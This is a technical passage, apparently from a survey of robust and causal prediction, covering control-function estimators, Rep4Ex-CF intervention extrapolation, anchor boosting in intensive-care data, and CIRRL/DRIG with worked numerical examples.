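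The third difficulty is the independence assumption, because incomes and house prices vary much more within a large city than within a farming county. The data also record all house prices above $500,000 as a single figure, so the noise cannot be additive near that ceiling.

None of this invalidates the result, since a predictor can be more robust than its competitors without meeting the conditions for an exact guarantee. But the experiment is evidence about performance on this data set and does not confirm the theorem. That evidence is also weaker than one would expect from 20,640 observations, because neighbouring block groups share most of their unmeasured characteristics. Each way of dividing the map is therefore closer to one observation of a shift than to thousands.

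### A failure: when Z changes only the spread

As the previous section noted, the BCF gives no protection in the variance-only example,

X = Ze + H, Y = −2X − 4H + N,

with e, H and N independent standard normals. Here M0 = 0, so the population version of the procedure returns the ordinary regression of Y on X.

If Z is standard normal in training, the least-squares linear fit has slope −4 and leaves the residual 2Ze − 2H + N. When the standard deviation of Z changes to k, the risk of this fit is 4k² + 5, while the risk of f0 is 17 for every k. Least squares has the lower risk in training, where k = 1 and its risk is 9. The two risks are equal at k = 1.73, and at k = 10 the risk of least squares is 405.

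A flexible regression does better than a straight line here. Very large values of X are more likely to come from a large Z than from a large H, so the conditional mean of H given X = x rises to about 1.3 and then falls towards 1 as x grows. The regression curve therefore ends up parallel to f0 and about 4 away from it, and its risk approaches 33 as k grows. That is still nearly twice the risk of f0, and it assumes that the regression estimates the curve accurately far from the centre of the data.

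With a finite sample, the outcome also depends on how the analyst chooses the rank q. In the 2024 version of Gnecco and colleagues' paper, the search for q starts at 1, so the procedure always assumes that Z moves X in at least one direction. With a single covariate, R̂ has no columns and the procedure returns f̂ alone. If Z does not actually move X, M̂ is only sampling error, so V̂ is almost identical to X and the regression splits one variable's effect between two near-copies of it. In the linear case, the slope is the ratio of two sampling errors, the same as the two-stage least squares estimate with an irrelevant instrument.

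Even a plot of the squared first-stage residuals against Z would show the problem, because the variance of V̂ is close to Z² + 1.

The same problem can arise when the instrument does affect the mean of X. Suppose X = Z + Ze + H, with Y as before. Z now shifts the mean of X, M0 is 1, and the instrument looks strong. But V = Ze + H, so V is highly informative about H when Z is near zero and much less informative when Z is large. The mean of H given V and Z is V/(1 + Z²). A control function that depends on V alone cannot represent this dependence on Z, and the flexible fit on X will generally absorb part of the difference.

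### Open cases

Gnecco and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to outcomes that affect the covariates and to instruments whose effect on X is not additive.

The first case is common in medicine, where a laboratory value may be a consequence of the disease that a doctor wants to predict. In a linear model it causes no difficulty. Let

X1 = Z + V1, Y = X1 + U, X2 = Y + e,

where U and e are independent standard normals. Substituting for Y gives X2 = Z + (V1 + U + e), which has the required form. The difference X2 − X1 equals U + e, so Z does not affect it, and the BCF can use it to predict U. The BCF is (x1 + x2)/2, with a risk of 0.5, half that of x1 alone.

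Now let Y = X1² + U instead. Then

X2 = Z² + 2ZV1 + V1² + U + e.

The first stage is misspecified even if the analyst adds Z² as a second instrument, even though Y still equals a function of X1 plus noise. The product 2ZV1 makes the spread of X2 depend on Z, and adding other functions of Z cannot remove this dependence.

An invariant predictor exists here. Since X2 − X1² = U + e, the function (x1² + x2)/2 leaves the residual (U − e)/2 and has risk 0.5 whatever happens to Z. The BCF cannot find this function because it uses only linear combinations of the covariates to get information about the noise, and X2 − X1² is not linear. HSIC-X-pen could find it in principle, because it places no restriction on the first stage.

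Changing the scale of the covariates can sometimes restore additivity. If Z multiplies every covariate by the same positive factor, as when hospitals calibrate a measuring device differently, taking logarithms turns that factor into an equal shift in every covariate. Differences between the log covariates then do not depend on the factor. This works only if the analyst knows how Z acts on X and the outcome noise is still additive and independent of Z.

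## Predicting the effect of unseen instrument values from learned features

Taking logarithms, as at the end of the previous section, helps only if the analyst knows in advance that this will make the effect of Z additive. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, learn a suitable transformation from the data. Their model has latent variables L between the instrument and the covariates:

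L = M0 Z + V

X = g0(L)

Y = f0(L) + U

As with the BCF, Z is independent of U and V jointly. L is unobserved, and the covariates X are a nonlinear transformation of it, as the pixels of an image depend on the positions of the objects in it. The structural function f0 now takes L as its argument.

The task also differs, because the forecaster must predict the mean outcome, written E[Y | do(Z = z*)], when someone sets Z to a value z* that the forecaster knows but that never occurred in training. In one of the paper's examples, Z is an action, L the hidden state of a system, X the observations of that state and Y the reward. The method is called Rep4Ex-CF, short for "representation learning for intervention extrapolation" with control functions.

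### Extrapolating in Z but not in L

Suppose first that L is observed. Setting Z to z* does not change the distribution of U and V, and U has mean zero, so

E[Y | do(Z = z*)] = E[f0(M0 z* + V)].

In the training data, regressing L on Z gives M0 and the residuals V, and the control-function regression of Y on L and V gives f0. The analyst then averages f0(M0 z* + V) over the sample residuals.

For example, let f0(l) = l², M0 = 1 and U = V + W, where V and W are independent standard normals, and let Z be uniform between −1 and 1. For z* = 3, the correct prediction is E[(3 + V)²] = 10. Regressing Y on L alone would give about 12.4, because a large L usually comes with a large V in training.

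The linear first stage determines how far the new Z moves L. Because V has full support, the training data contain values of L in the region it moves to, even when Z is outside its training support. f0 can therefore have any smooth shape, whereas NILE had to assume that f0 is linear beyond the data. If V were uniform between −1 and 1, L would stay between −2 and 2 in training but lie between 2 and 4 at z* = 3, and the training data would contain no information about f0 in the new range.

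Full support guarantees that such observations occur, but they can be rare. Only 2.3% of observations at Z = 1 have L above 3, as do 0.4% over the whole training distribution. A sample of 10,000 has about 42 such observations, and about two with L above 4. At z* = 3, half of the distribution of L lies above 3 and 16% above 4, so a regression forest that levels off at L = 3 would predict 7.1 instead of 10. For z* = 6, the formula still gives the correct answer, 37, but practically no training sample could be used to learn the necessary values of f0.

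More variation in V helps. If V had a standard deviation of 2, L would exceed 3 in 16% of observations at Z = 1. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) uses the same effect in models without a separate L, where a nonlinear function g acts on the sum of the covariate and noise. It proves that if g is strictly monotone, the full distribution of the outcome can determine g outside the training range, and that larger noise makes this easier. Rep4Ex-CF does not need monotonicity because it works with L itself.

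### Why not regress the outcome on the instrument?

Since Z is unconfounded, E[Y | do(Z = z)] equals E[Y | Z = z] at every training value. In the example, this regression curve is z² + 1, observed only for z between −1 and 1. Extending it to z* = 3 as a constant gives 2, and extending it along its tangent at z = 1 gives 6.

Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the curve alone can be insufficient for predicting the effect of unseen values of Z. They use two models in which L = −Z + V and Z lies between 0 and 1 in training. The mean outcome is the probability that L falls between −1 and 1 in the first model, and between −2 and 0 in the second. They choose different distributions of V so that this probability is 1/6 in both models at every training value of Z. If Z is set between −3 and −2, the mean outcome is 1/6 in the first model and 1/12 in the second. An analyst who observed L could use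 the distribution of V to tell the models apart.

The densities in this counterexample have jumps. If V is normal instead, the regression curve is so smooth that its values on an interval determine it everywhere in theory, but this helps little in practice. Suppose f0 were higher by 10 wherever l exceeds 4. The correct prediction at z* = 3 would rise by 1.6, but the regression curve would rise by only 0.014 at Z = 1 and by less elsewhere in the observed range, too little to detect in a sample of 10,000. In a plot of Y against L, the about two observations with L above 4 would each be about 10 higher.

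### When the forecaster knows the test value of Z

If the forecaster sees both L and z*, the first-stage noise is no longer hidden, because V = L − M0 z*. The prediction can then include the control function:

E[Y | L = l, do(Z = z*)] = f0(l) + γ0(l − M0 z*).

V has the same distribution as in training, so γ0 does not have to extrapolate either.

In the example, γ0(v) = v. For a case with l = 3.5, the prediction is 12.25 + 0.5 = 12.75 if z* = 3, and 12.25 − 1.5 = 10.75 if z* = 5. The table shows the risks at z* = 3 with unlimited training data.

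| What the forecaster sees | Predictor | Risk at z* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| z* only | 10 | 52 |
| L only | Least squares from training | 6.8 |
| L only | f0(l) = l² | 2 |
| L and z* | l² + (l − 3) | 1 |

The worst-case predictors in the earlier sections could not use the test value of Z. For instance, the BCF of Gnecco and colleagues is f0 here and has a risk of 2. Knowing z* lowers the risk to 1, and the previous section called this difference the "price of invariance".

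The correction depends on an accurate value of z*. If the forecaster believes z* is 3 when it is 4, the corrected prediction also has a risk of 2, and an error of 2 in z* raises the risk to 5. For a new hospital, z* may be unknown, but since V has mean zero, the average of L over its patients estimates M0 z*. With 100 patients, the estimation error would add only about 0.01 to the risk in this example. The correction still requires the hospital to differ from the others only by a shift in L.

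### Which transformations of the features are good enough?

When L is latent, the method must recover it from X with an encoder φ, a function that turns X into as many numbers as L has components. The encoder need not return L itself. It is enough that

φ(g0(l)) = Hl + c

for some invertible matrix H and vector c, which Saengkyongam and colleagues call identifying L up to an affine transformation. The first stage is then still linear in Z, and the second stage compensates for H and c. If φ returns 2L + 5, for example, the regression on Z has slope 2 and intercept 5, and the structural function of the feature w is ((w − 5)/2)². At z* = 3 its mean is E[((6 + 2V)/2)²] = 10, as before.

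A nonlinear distortion of the latent variables can cause errors when extrapolating to unseen instrument values. Results in nonlinear independent component analysis, which recovers latent variables from their mixtures, often identify each variable only up to an unknown nonlinear transformation. If the encoder returned L³, the mean of its output at Z = z would be z³ + 3z, and a straight line fitted to that mean between z = −1 and z = 1 would be far too low at z = 3.

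*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu et al., 2026) gives a general criterion for such problems. If two models agree at every training value of Z, some transformation links their latent variables and matches how the latent distribution changes between those values. The models agree at a new value exactly when the transformation also matches the change there. Here an affine transformation turns a shift of M0 z into a shift of HM0 z. Both shifts are linear in z, so a match on the training values extends to all others.

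### Linear invariance

The same property gives a way to find the encoder. Let WZ + α be the best linear prediction of φ(X) from Z. An encoder is linearly invariant if

E[φ(X) − (WZ + α) | Z = z] = 0 for every training value z.

The encoder that returns L satisfies this condition, but the one that returns L³ does not. A constant encoder satisfies it too, so Saengkyongam and colleagues also require φ to be invertible on the possible values of X. They prove that these two conditions hold exactly when φ identifies L up to an affine transformation.

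The proof uses the function h(l) = φ(g0(l)). Linear invariance means that E[h(M0 z + V)] is linear in z, so the average slope of h over the distribution of V is the same at every training value of z. The theorem assumes that V has an analytic density, meaning one that a convergent power series describes around each point, and this extends the equality to all z. It also assumes that the characteristic function of V has no zeros, so if the slope of h varied, its average over V would also vary with z. The slope must therefore be constant, and h is affine. Normal distributions meet both assumptions.

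The training values of Z must also fill some open region, which rules out hospital labels as instruments. Both g0 and φ must be differentiable with bounded slopes. This excludes an exponential g0, but the argument requires the bound only for the combined function h, so it still works for an exponential g0 if φ takes logarithms.

"Completely" is a weak guarantee in a finite sample. Suppose the encoder returns L + 0.2 sin(4L), which is invertible but violates linear invariance. Averaging over a standard normal V removes almost all of the sine term, as it did for moment conditions on f0, so no realistic sample would show the violation. The control function avoids this problem in the second stage, but relying on linear invariance brings it back in the first, where only the smoothness of the fitted encoder prevents such terms.

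### The two-stage algorithm

The first stage trains an autoencoder, here a pair of neural networks in which φ compresses X and a decoder η reconstructs it. The loss is

E‖X − η(φ(X))‖² + λQ(φ).

The reconstruction error favours an invertible encoder, since nothing can rebuild X from features that have lost information. The penalty Q enforces linear invariance. With r for the residual φ(X) − (WZ + α), and r′ and Z′ for the same quantities in a second, independent observation,

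Q(φ) = E[rᵀr′ k(Z, Z′)],

where k is a Gaussian kernel, as in HSIC. If the residuals tend to be positive in one range of Z and negative in another, pairs with similar Z have residuals of the same sign and Q is positive. It is zero exactly when the encoder is linearly invariant.

The second stage runs the control-function regression with φ(X) in place of L. To predict at z*, it adds each first-stage residual in the sample to Wz* + α, applies the fitted function of φ(X) to each sum, and averages the results. The training mean of Y determines the constant.

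A larger λ makes the features closer to linear in Z but worsens the reconstruction. Saengkyongam and colleagues choose the largest candidate λ that raises the reconstruction error by less than 20% compared with an autoencoder without the penalty. Alternatively, they suggest choosing the smallest λ at which a test no longer rejects linear invariance, similar to PULSE.

### Simulations

In the first experiment, a random neural network turned two or four latent variables L into ten covariates. Each dataset had 1,000 observations and as many instruments Z as latent variables, with each instrument drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Saengkyongam and colleagues regressed the true L on the learned features and reported the R-squared, which is 1 when the features identify L perfectly up to an affine transformation. As the effect of Z on L grew, the R-squared of the penalised autoencoder approached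 1. An ordinary autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, which pushes its features towards a standard normal distribution, scored much lower.

The other experiments tested the whole procedure on 10,000 observations, repeated ten times. In one of them, a single latent variable determined two covariates, with

f0(l) = −2l + 10 sin(l), U = V³/5 + noise.

In training, Z was uniform between −γ and γ, with γ equal to 0.2, 0.7 or 1.2. A neural network trained to predict Y from Z failed outside the training range. Rep4Ex-CF improved as γ increased, and its extrapolation was almost perfect at 1.2. In a variant with γ = 1.2, changing the correlation between U and V from 0 to 0.9 made little difference to Rep4Ex-CF's accuracy.

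The last design had 2, 4 or 10 latent variables, an equal number of instruments, and 10 covariates. Every instrument lay between −1 and 1 in training and between −3 and −1 at test time. Rep4Ex-CF had a much lower error than the network trained on Z and about the same error as a version given the true L, so having to learn the features reduced accuracy only slightly in this design.

All of these data came from the assumed model, with a linear first stage and normal V. In the last design, f0 was a random network of tanh units, which level off for large inputs, so errors far from the data matter less than they would for l². The main competitor was also weak, because a regression of Y on Z has no principled way to extrapolate. The comparison did not include a control-function regression on the features of an ordinary autoencoder, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from linear invariance.

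### Linearity beyond the training values

A linear first stage can fit well in training and still fail at z*. In the example, let L = Z − 0.05Z³ + V, with L observed. Between Z = −1 and Z = 1, the curve differs from the best straight line by at most 0.02, too little to detect in a sample of 10,000. The fitted slope is 0.97, so the method predicts 9.5 at z* = 3, while the true mean is 3.7. Christiansen and colleagues' impossibility result for unrestricted first stages implies that no method can fix this problem in general.

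Saengkyongam and colleagues propose two relaxations. As with the BCF, the analyst can first apply a known nonlinear function to Z. The model also allows an unknown invertible transformation of the whole sum M0 Z + V, because this transformation can be treated as part of g0. The latent variables can therefore depend nonlinearly on Z, provided that Z and V are additive on some scale.

As a check, they suggest comparing cross-validation on random splits with cross-validation in which the held-out values of Z lie outside the range used for fitting. A large gap in accuracy is a warning, but a small gap is weaker evidence because the comparison covers only the observed range of Z and would miss the cubic term above.

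### Fewer instruments than latent variables

Rep4Ex-CF needs at least as many instruments as latent variables, while the BCF does not. An example with one instrument Z and two latent variables shows what can go wrong when there are too few instruments. Let L1 = Z + V1 and L2 = V2, with V1 and V2 independent standard normals. An encoder that returns L1(1 + ½ tanh(L2)) and L2 is invertible, and its features have means z and 0 at Z = z, so it is linearly invariant. But raising Z by 1 raises the first feature by between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on L2, while the second stage assumes an increase of 1 whatever the value of L2.

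The restriction is severe for images or text, where the instrument affects few of the things that vary. Saengkyongam and colleagues relax it only when L lies in a linear subspace that M0 Z and V both fill. *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (Lin, Lan and Syrgkanis, 2025) splits the latent variables into a part that Z shifts linearly and a part unrelated to Z. Only the first part is then limited to as many dimensions as there are instruments. But the paper assumes that Z, the first-stage noise and the second part are jointly independent, and it requires the first-stage residual to be independent of Z, which excludes the encoder above.

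They aim to find a change in the features that raises the outcome, not to predict the effect of a new Z. In one test they coloured images of handwritten digits. Two instruments and two confounders determined the colour, and the outcome was the sum of its red, green and blue values. They then used an instrumental-variable regression to choose a direction and moved the learned features one unit along it. On the largest sample, the mean outcome rose from −0.47 to −0.41 with an ordinary autoencoder, whose features mostly described the shape of the digit. It rose from −0.71 to 0.26 with two instrument-guided features, and from −0.25 to 1.05 with ten features and the full set of independence penalties. The extra features could encode the shape, so shape and colour no longer had to share the same two features.

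### Noisy covariates and real data

The model also requires X to determine L exactly. When Saengkyongam and colleagues added normal noise to X in the design with one latent variable, Rep4Ex-CF still extrapolated well as long as the noise was moderate, but they have no theorem for this case.

*Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues, 2025) discusses two ways to handle noise in X in a closely related model. One counts the noise as additional latent variables, which makes it harder to have enough instruments. The other applies to additive noise and reduces the problem to the noiseless case. That is enough to predict the distribution of X, which is the paper's aim, but a control function requires the value of V for each observation, and noise in X hides it.

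Their model replaces the continuous instrument with a finite set of experimental conditions, such as switching off particular genes. Each condition shifts the latent variables by a fixed amount, and V is normally distributed. If the shifts span the latent space, the model can predict the effect of any new condition whose shift is a linear combination of those in training. For example, it can predict the effect of switching off two genes together from data on switching off each alone.

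In simulations with little noise, the method clearly outperformed a linear version that adds the shifts directly to the observed measurements. It was less accurate when the new condition moved the latent variables mostly outside the region covered in training, because it had too little data there, as in the example with z* = 3. Von Kügelgen and colleagues then used measurements of about 8,200 genes in about 88,600 leukaemia cells under 236 gene perturbations to predict the effects of unseen pairs of perturbations. Their method did better than earlier deep-learning methods but only about as well as the linear version, and a second data set showed a similar pattern. They suggest that the measurements are too noisy for the nonlinear features to help. These experiments test the assumption of additive latent shifts, but they have no separate outcome Y and no control function, so they don't test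 the second stage of Rep4Ex-CF on real data.

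## Nonlinear methods for shifts of limited strength

Most of the nonlinear methods so far aim for a predictor that works however far Z shifts. A forecaster who expects only moderate shifts loses accuracy by requiring this invariance, as we saw with the BCF, and may never need the protection it gives. A nonlinear version of anchor regression, with a guarantee for shifts up to a chosen size, would avoid this loss, but such guarantees are much harder to prove in nonlinear models.

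### Why the linear argument breaks down

Anchor regression relies on two properties of linear models. If Z doubles, the part of the residual that Z predicts also doubles, and the variance of the rest stays the same. The analyst can therefore compute the risk under a larger shift by multiplying one term of the training risk by γ.

Nonlinear predictors have neither property. In the first section's example, where X = Z + V and Y = X + V, take f(x) = x + 0.1(x² − 2), whose residual has zero correlation with Z. Its anchor objective at γ = 100 is 1.08. In a linear model, this would be the worst-case risk for standard deviations of Z up to k = 10, but the actual risk of f at k = 10 is 303.

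A flexible regression of the residual on Z would detect the problem but not show how large it is. The mean residual at Z = z is −0.1(z² − 1), and including it raises the objective only to 3.06. Between k = 1 and k = 10, the average square of this mean rises from 0.02 to 298, far more than a factor of 100. The remaining variance rises from 1.06 to 5.02. The risk now depends on the whole distribution of Z and on the shape of f far from the training data.

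One can either minimize the anchor objective over nonlinear functions anyway and check by experiment whether it helps, or look for features of X in which the model is linear, so that the original proof applies.

### Anchor boosting

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, took the first route. He kept the objective of anchor regression, including the linear regression of the residual on Z, and replaced the linear predictor with any function f. His algorithm, anchor boosting, builds f in small steps:

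1. Start with f = 0.
2. For each observation, compute the residual plus (γ − 1) times the part of the residual that Z predicts.
3. Fit a standard regression method, such as a random forest, to these numbers using X alone.
4. Add a tenth of the fitted function to f, and return to step 2.

Suppose Z is a hospital label, γ is 7, and the residuals in one hospital average 2. A patient there with a residual of 0.5 has the value 0.5 + (7 − 1) × 2 = 12.5 in the next regression. The regression cannot use the hospital label, so it raises the predictions for covariate values that are common in that hospital. With γ = 1, the correction is zero and the method is ordinary boosting.

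Bühlmann stops the iteration when the objective reaches its minimum, or continues until it is 10% above the minimum. He tested the method on simulated data with 300 training observations, ten covariates and two anchor variables, and set γ to 7 without tuning. The outcome depended on two covariates, either through step functions alone or through step functions plus a linear term. The base learner was a random forest or a linear regression followed by a forest on its residuals. The table shows how much anchor boosting reduced the median absolute error compared with using the same learner alone.

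| Outcome function and shift | Random forest | Linear regression plus forest |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, moderate shift | 23.2% | 23.5% |
| Steps, strong shift | 28.6% | 65.6% |
| Steps and linear term, moderate shift | 12.5% | 19.5% |
| Steps and linear term, strong shift | −100.8% | 83.3% |

Anchor boosting failed in one case, where it doubled the error. A forest cannot extrapolate a linear trend beyond the range of the training data, and under a strong shift most of the test data lie outside that range.

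The gain of 83.3% is so large because the baseline, linear regression plus forest used alone, did very badly. The same anchor boosting model reduced the median error by only 15.2% compared with a plain random forest. Together, these figures imply that the baseline had about five times the error of the plain forest. It had extended a confounded slope far beyond the training data.

Bühlmann proves a result for the limit of infinite γ. If the mean of the residual is linear in Z, then a function whose residual has mean zero and no correlation with Z keeps the same mean residual under every intervention on Z. The linearity condition always holds for a categorical Z. But the result concerns only the mean, and the sawtooth function in the first section met this requirement while its risk doubled. The result also does not cover finite γ, the case of interest here.

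### Setting all the leaves of a tree together

Londschien, Burger, Rätsch and Bühlmann developed a second version in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They minimize

½‖Y − f‖² + ½(γ − 1)‖P(Y − f)‖²,

where P(Y − f) is the part of the residuals that a linear regression on Z predicts. This is Bühlmann's objective up to a constant factor. The difference lies in how each step of the boosting works.

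The base learner is a decision tree, which sorts the observations into groups called leaves and predicts one value per leaf. Ordinary boosting sets each value to the average of the numbers being fitted, which is a poor choice when γ is large. If a leaf contains exactly the patients of one hospital and their residuals average r, the numbers being fitted average γr, although adding r would remove the error. With a step size of 0.1, each round multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1γ, so the error grows when γ is above 20.

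The new version chooses all the leaf values of a tree jointly to minimize the objective. If M records which leaf each observation falls in and g is the gradient of the loss, the values are

−(MᵀQM)⁻¹Mᵀg, with Q = I + (γ − 1)P.

The loss is quadratic, so this formula gives the exact minimum for the tree. In the example, it sets the leaf to r. The team found that training diverged without this change whenever γ was 50 or more, even with step sizes of 0.001 or less. With the change, they could train 1,000 trees on a million observations in about a minute.

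For yes-or-no outcomes, they replace the squared error with the likelihood of a probit model, which uses the normal distribution function to turn a score into a probability. The more common logistic function would make the penalized loss non-convex.

The team consider the trees' constant extrapolation the cautious choice because predictions stay within the range of observed outcomes, while a linear model can produce extreme values when it is wrong. They state that the guarantee of linear anchor regression does not carry over to the boosted version, and they cite only Bühlmann's result on the mean residual. In the boosted version, γ is a tuning parameter, and setting it to 4 does not guarantee protection against shifts with four times the training variance.

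### The intensive-care study

The team applied both the linear and the boosted method to nine databases with about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations.

| Database | Country | Patients | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU (207 hospitals) | USA | 188,257 | Training and testing |
| MIMIC-IV | USA | 65,204 | Training and testing |
| HiRID | Switzerland | 33,586 | Training and testing |
| MIMIC-III (2001–2008 part) | USA | 27,337 | Training and testing |
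| SICdb | Austria | 21,403 | Training and testing |
| AUMCdb | Netherlands | 19,993 | Training and testing |
| NWICU (12 hospitals) | USA | 22,969 | Testing only |
| PICdb (children) | China | 12,565 | Testing only |
| Zigong (suspected infections) | China | 2,583 | Testing only |

The two continuous outcomes were the logarithm of blood lactate four hours ahead and the logarithm of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. The other two were the onset of circulatory failure within eight hours and the onset of severe acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Each task had 100 to 200 covariates summarizing a patient's recent vital signs, laboratory results and treatments.

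The databases differ in equipment, treatment policies and patients. Circulatory failure, for example, followed 17.8% of the labelled observations in eICU and 1.2% of those in PICdb. The anchor Z was the name of the database. To test on one of the first six databases, the team trained on the other five. To test on the last three, they trained on all of the first six.

For creatinine, anchor boosting reduced the mean squared error by about 1% on eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and NWICU, and by about 3% on the children's database, PICdb, compared with the same method at γ = 1. The paper reports no such gain for AUMCdb, MIMIC-IV, SICdb or Zigong. The linear method gave gains of 1% to 3% on SICdb, Zigong and PICdb.

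For kidney injury, the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of accuracy for rare events, improved by about 4% on the children's database and by about 1% on some of the others. For lactate and circulatory failure, the penalty helped on some databases, often the three reserved for testing. The team acknowledge that it did not help everywhere.

To judge whether a gain of 1% is worth having, the team estimated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model from its own data. On MIMIC-III, matching the best anchor boosting model took about twice as many patients as matching ordinary boosting. The percentage gain was largest on the children's database, but fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match either model there. A small hospital with some data of its own may therefore gain more from using those data to update the leaf values, which the team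 also tested, than from choosing a better γ.

### Choosing γ in practice

These gains come from curves over a range of γ, so they show what a good choice of γ could achieve. To choose γ without data from the target, the team left out one training database at a time and picked the γ with the lowest average error on the omitted databases. This usually gave a γ between 1 and 4, which suited the six similar databases but was too small for the three unusual ones.

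Minimizing the worst error instead of the average would fit the theory better, but some databases are harder to predict than others, and these differences were much larger than any effect of the penalty. The worst error then occurs in the noisiest database, not the most shifted one. In *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, Londschien shows that the linear guarantee still holds when noise levels differ between environments. However, the guarantee then bounds the risk under a shift combined with the average training noise, so the risk at a single noisy hospital can still exceed the bound.

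The choice of Z mattered less than the theory suggests. The penalty still improved some predictions when Z consisted of diagnosis codes. Hospitals assign these codes at the end of a stay, so they violate the assumption that Z comes first. The team take this as a sign of robustness to invalid anchors, but the penalty may also have helped for reasons that have little to do with the causal model.

They also tried patient identifiers as Z, which creates a sampling problem. A patient's average residual contains noise as well as a real shift, and Londschien calculates that this noise limits the effective γ to about the number of observations per environment, however large a γ the analyst sets.

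### Features in which the shifts are linear

Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, took the second route and proved a guarantee for shifts of limited size. They assume that some function φ turns the covariates X into latent variables L = φ(X), and that L and Y together follow a linear model:

(L, Y) = B(L, Y) + ε + δ.

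B contains the linear effects of these variables on each other. The components of the noise ε may be correlated, which allows for hidden confounding. The shift δ differs between environments and is independent of ε. One training environment, the reference, has no shift.

The method, CIRRL, has two steps. First, an autoencoder learns features of X, with a penalty that pushes them towards a normal distribution within each environment. Under suitable conditions, such as a piecewise linear map from L to X, these features equal L up to an affine transformation. Rep4Ex-CF, described in the previous section, also needs features with this property.

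The second step fits a linear predictor bᵀL on the features with DRIG, a relative of anchor regression that also uses differences in variance between environments. It minimizes

R₀(b) + γ Σ wₑ(Rₑ(b) − R₀(b)),

where R₀ is the risk in the reference environment, Rₑ the risk in environment e, and wₑ a weight.

For example, let L = V and Y = L + V in the reference environment, and let a second environment add a standard normal Z to L. The forecaster sees only X = exp(L). With equal weights and γ = 6, the objective for the predictor b log x is (2 − b)² + 3(1 − b)², which is smallest at b = 1.25. The resulting predictor, 1.25 log x, has risk at most 0.75 for shifts in L with variance up to 3. A linear method applied to X would have no such guarantee, because adding Z to L multiplies X by exp(Z).

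Sola and colleagues prove that the DRIG objective equals the largest risk over all shifts whose second moments stay within a bound set by γ and the training shifts. Their main theorem is that no square-integrable function of X, even a nonlinear one, has a lower worst-case risk over this set than DRIG. The theorem requires that ε and the shifts have elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal, and that the average shift affects Y only through L.

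With normal variables, the proof uses two facts. The largest shift in the set is the worst one for every linear predictor, and under that shift the mean of Y given L is linear in L, so no nonlinear function can predict better than the best linear one. For other elliptical distributions, the second fact requires a more careful argument because the sum of two independent elliptical vectors is not always elliptical.

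This guarantee requires a narrower model than Rep4Ex-CF, which allows Y to depend on L through any smooth function. Here that dependence must be linear, so all the nonlinearity lies between L and X. The theorem also assumes that the encoder has recovered L up to an affine transformation, which it can do only approximately from a finite sample.

### Tests of CIRRL

In the simulation, a polynomial turned two latent variables into ten covariates. Sola and colleagues drew 2,000 observations from a reference environment and from each of four shifted ones. They compared CIRRL with two neural networks. One was trained to minimize ordinary prediction error, and the other was trained with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which searches for features on which the same predictor is best in every environment.

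CIRRL had the lowest error under the test shifts, even when the test data came from a skewed chi-squared distribution, which violates the theorem's assumption. Very large values of γ made its predictions worse, as expected when the test shifts are limited. IRM did worse than the ordinary network, and the paper suggests the same explanation.

The second test used measurements of gene activity in single human cells. One of the ten most active genes was the outcome and the other nine were the covariates. Training used 11,485 unperturbed cells and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells each. The experimenters had suppressed one of the ten genes in each training environment, and other genes in the test environments. CIRRL generally had lower errors than both networks, especially at larger γ, and its performance levelled off above γ = 10.

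This experiment supports the idea of limited shifts less clearly than the simulation does, because a large γ raised only the median error over test environments, and only slightly. The comparison omits DRIG applied directly to the gene measurements, so it cannot show how much the learned features contributed.

Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, point out that analysts can train any nonlinear function with the DRIG objective, but that DRIG's guarantee no longer follows. They propose an additional penalty on differences in a predictor's squared error between low and high predictions. At finite strength, this penalty protects nonlinear predictors against changes in how often different predictions occur.

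Such changes do not alter the distribution of Y given X, whereas a shift in Z under hidden confounding generally does. The new guarantee therefore complements DRIG's but cannot replace it. On single-cell data, combining both penalties gave the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

### Shifts in directions that training never showed

All of these methods protect against larger versions of the shifts seen in training. Kostin and colleagues, whose general idea appeared earlier, alongside the NILE impossibility results, analyze shifts in new directions in the linear case.

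In the first section's example with two covariates, X1 = Z + V, X2 = V + W and Y = X1 + V, the data cannot determine the causal effect of X2 on Y. Suppose the analyst knows only that this effect lies between −1 and 1, and that X2 may shift by an amount with mean square s. For a predictor x1 + bx2 with positive b, the worst-case risk over all models that fit is

s(1 + b)² + (1 − b)² + b².

The first term is the risk that the new shift adds if the true effect and b have opposite signs. The best coefficient is (1 − s)/(2 + s) for s up to 1, and zero for larger s. At s = 0.1 it is 0.43, a little below ½, the best coefficient when X2 never shifts. At s = 1 the predictor should ignore X2, which gives a worst-case risk of 2, compared with 2.75 for a coefficient of ½.

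Kostin and colleagues prove the general version. They need a bound on the size of the causal coefficients, because without one the worst-case risk can be infinite. For large shifts in new directions, the best predictor does not use those directions. For small shifts it approaches anchor regression, and for intermediate shifts it uses the new directions partially. Even the best predictor's risk grows in proportion to the mean square of the new shift, but the risk of anchor regression generally grows faster.

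They tested this on 28 prediction problems from single-cell data. Each problem was to predict the activity of one gene from the activity of the three genes most strongly correlated with it. They trained on unperturbed cells plus cells in which the experimenters had suppressed one of the three, then tested on mixtures of that perturbation and the other two.

When the test data contained only the familiar perturbation, anchor regression and DRIG were best. Once some of the data came from a new perturbation, both did worse than ordinary least squares. The new estimator then did better than all three, and its error stayed fairly stable as the perturbations became stronger.

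The ranking of methods depends on something that cannot be determined from the training data. CIRRL's test on suppressed genes outside its training set probably also included shifts in new directions. If so, its theorem does not cover its good results there. Kostin and colleagues expect their approach to extend to linear shifts of latent variables, but their formulas apply only to linear models.

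### The case against invariance

When the distribution of the hidden confounder changes between environments, the relation between X and Y changes too. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that a predictor should then learn these differences instead of aiming for invariance, which discards them.

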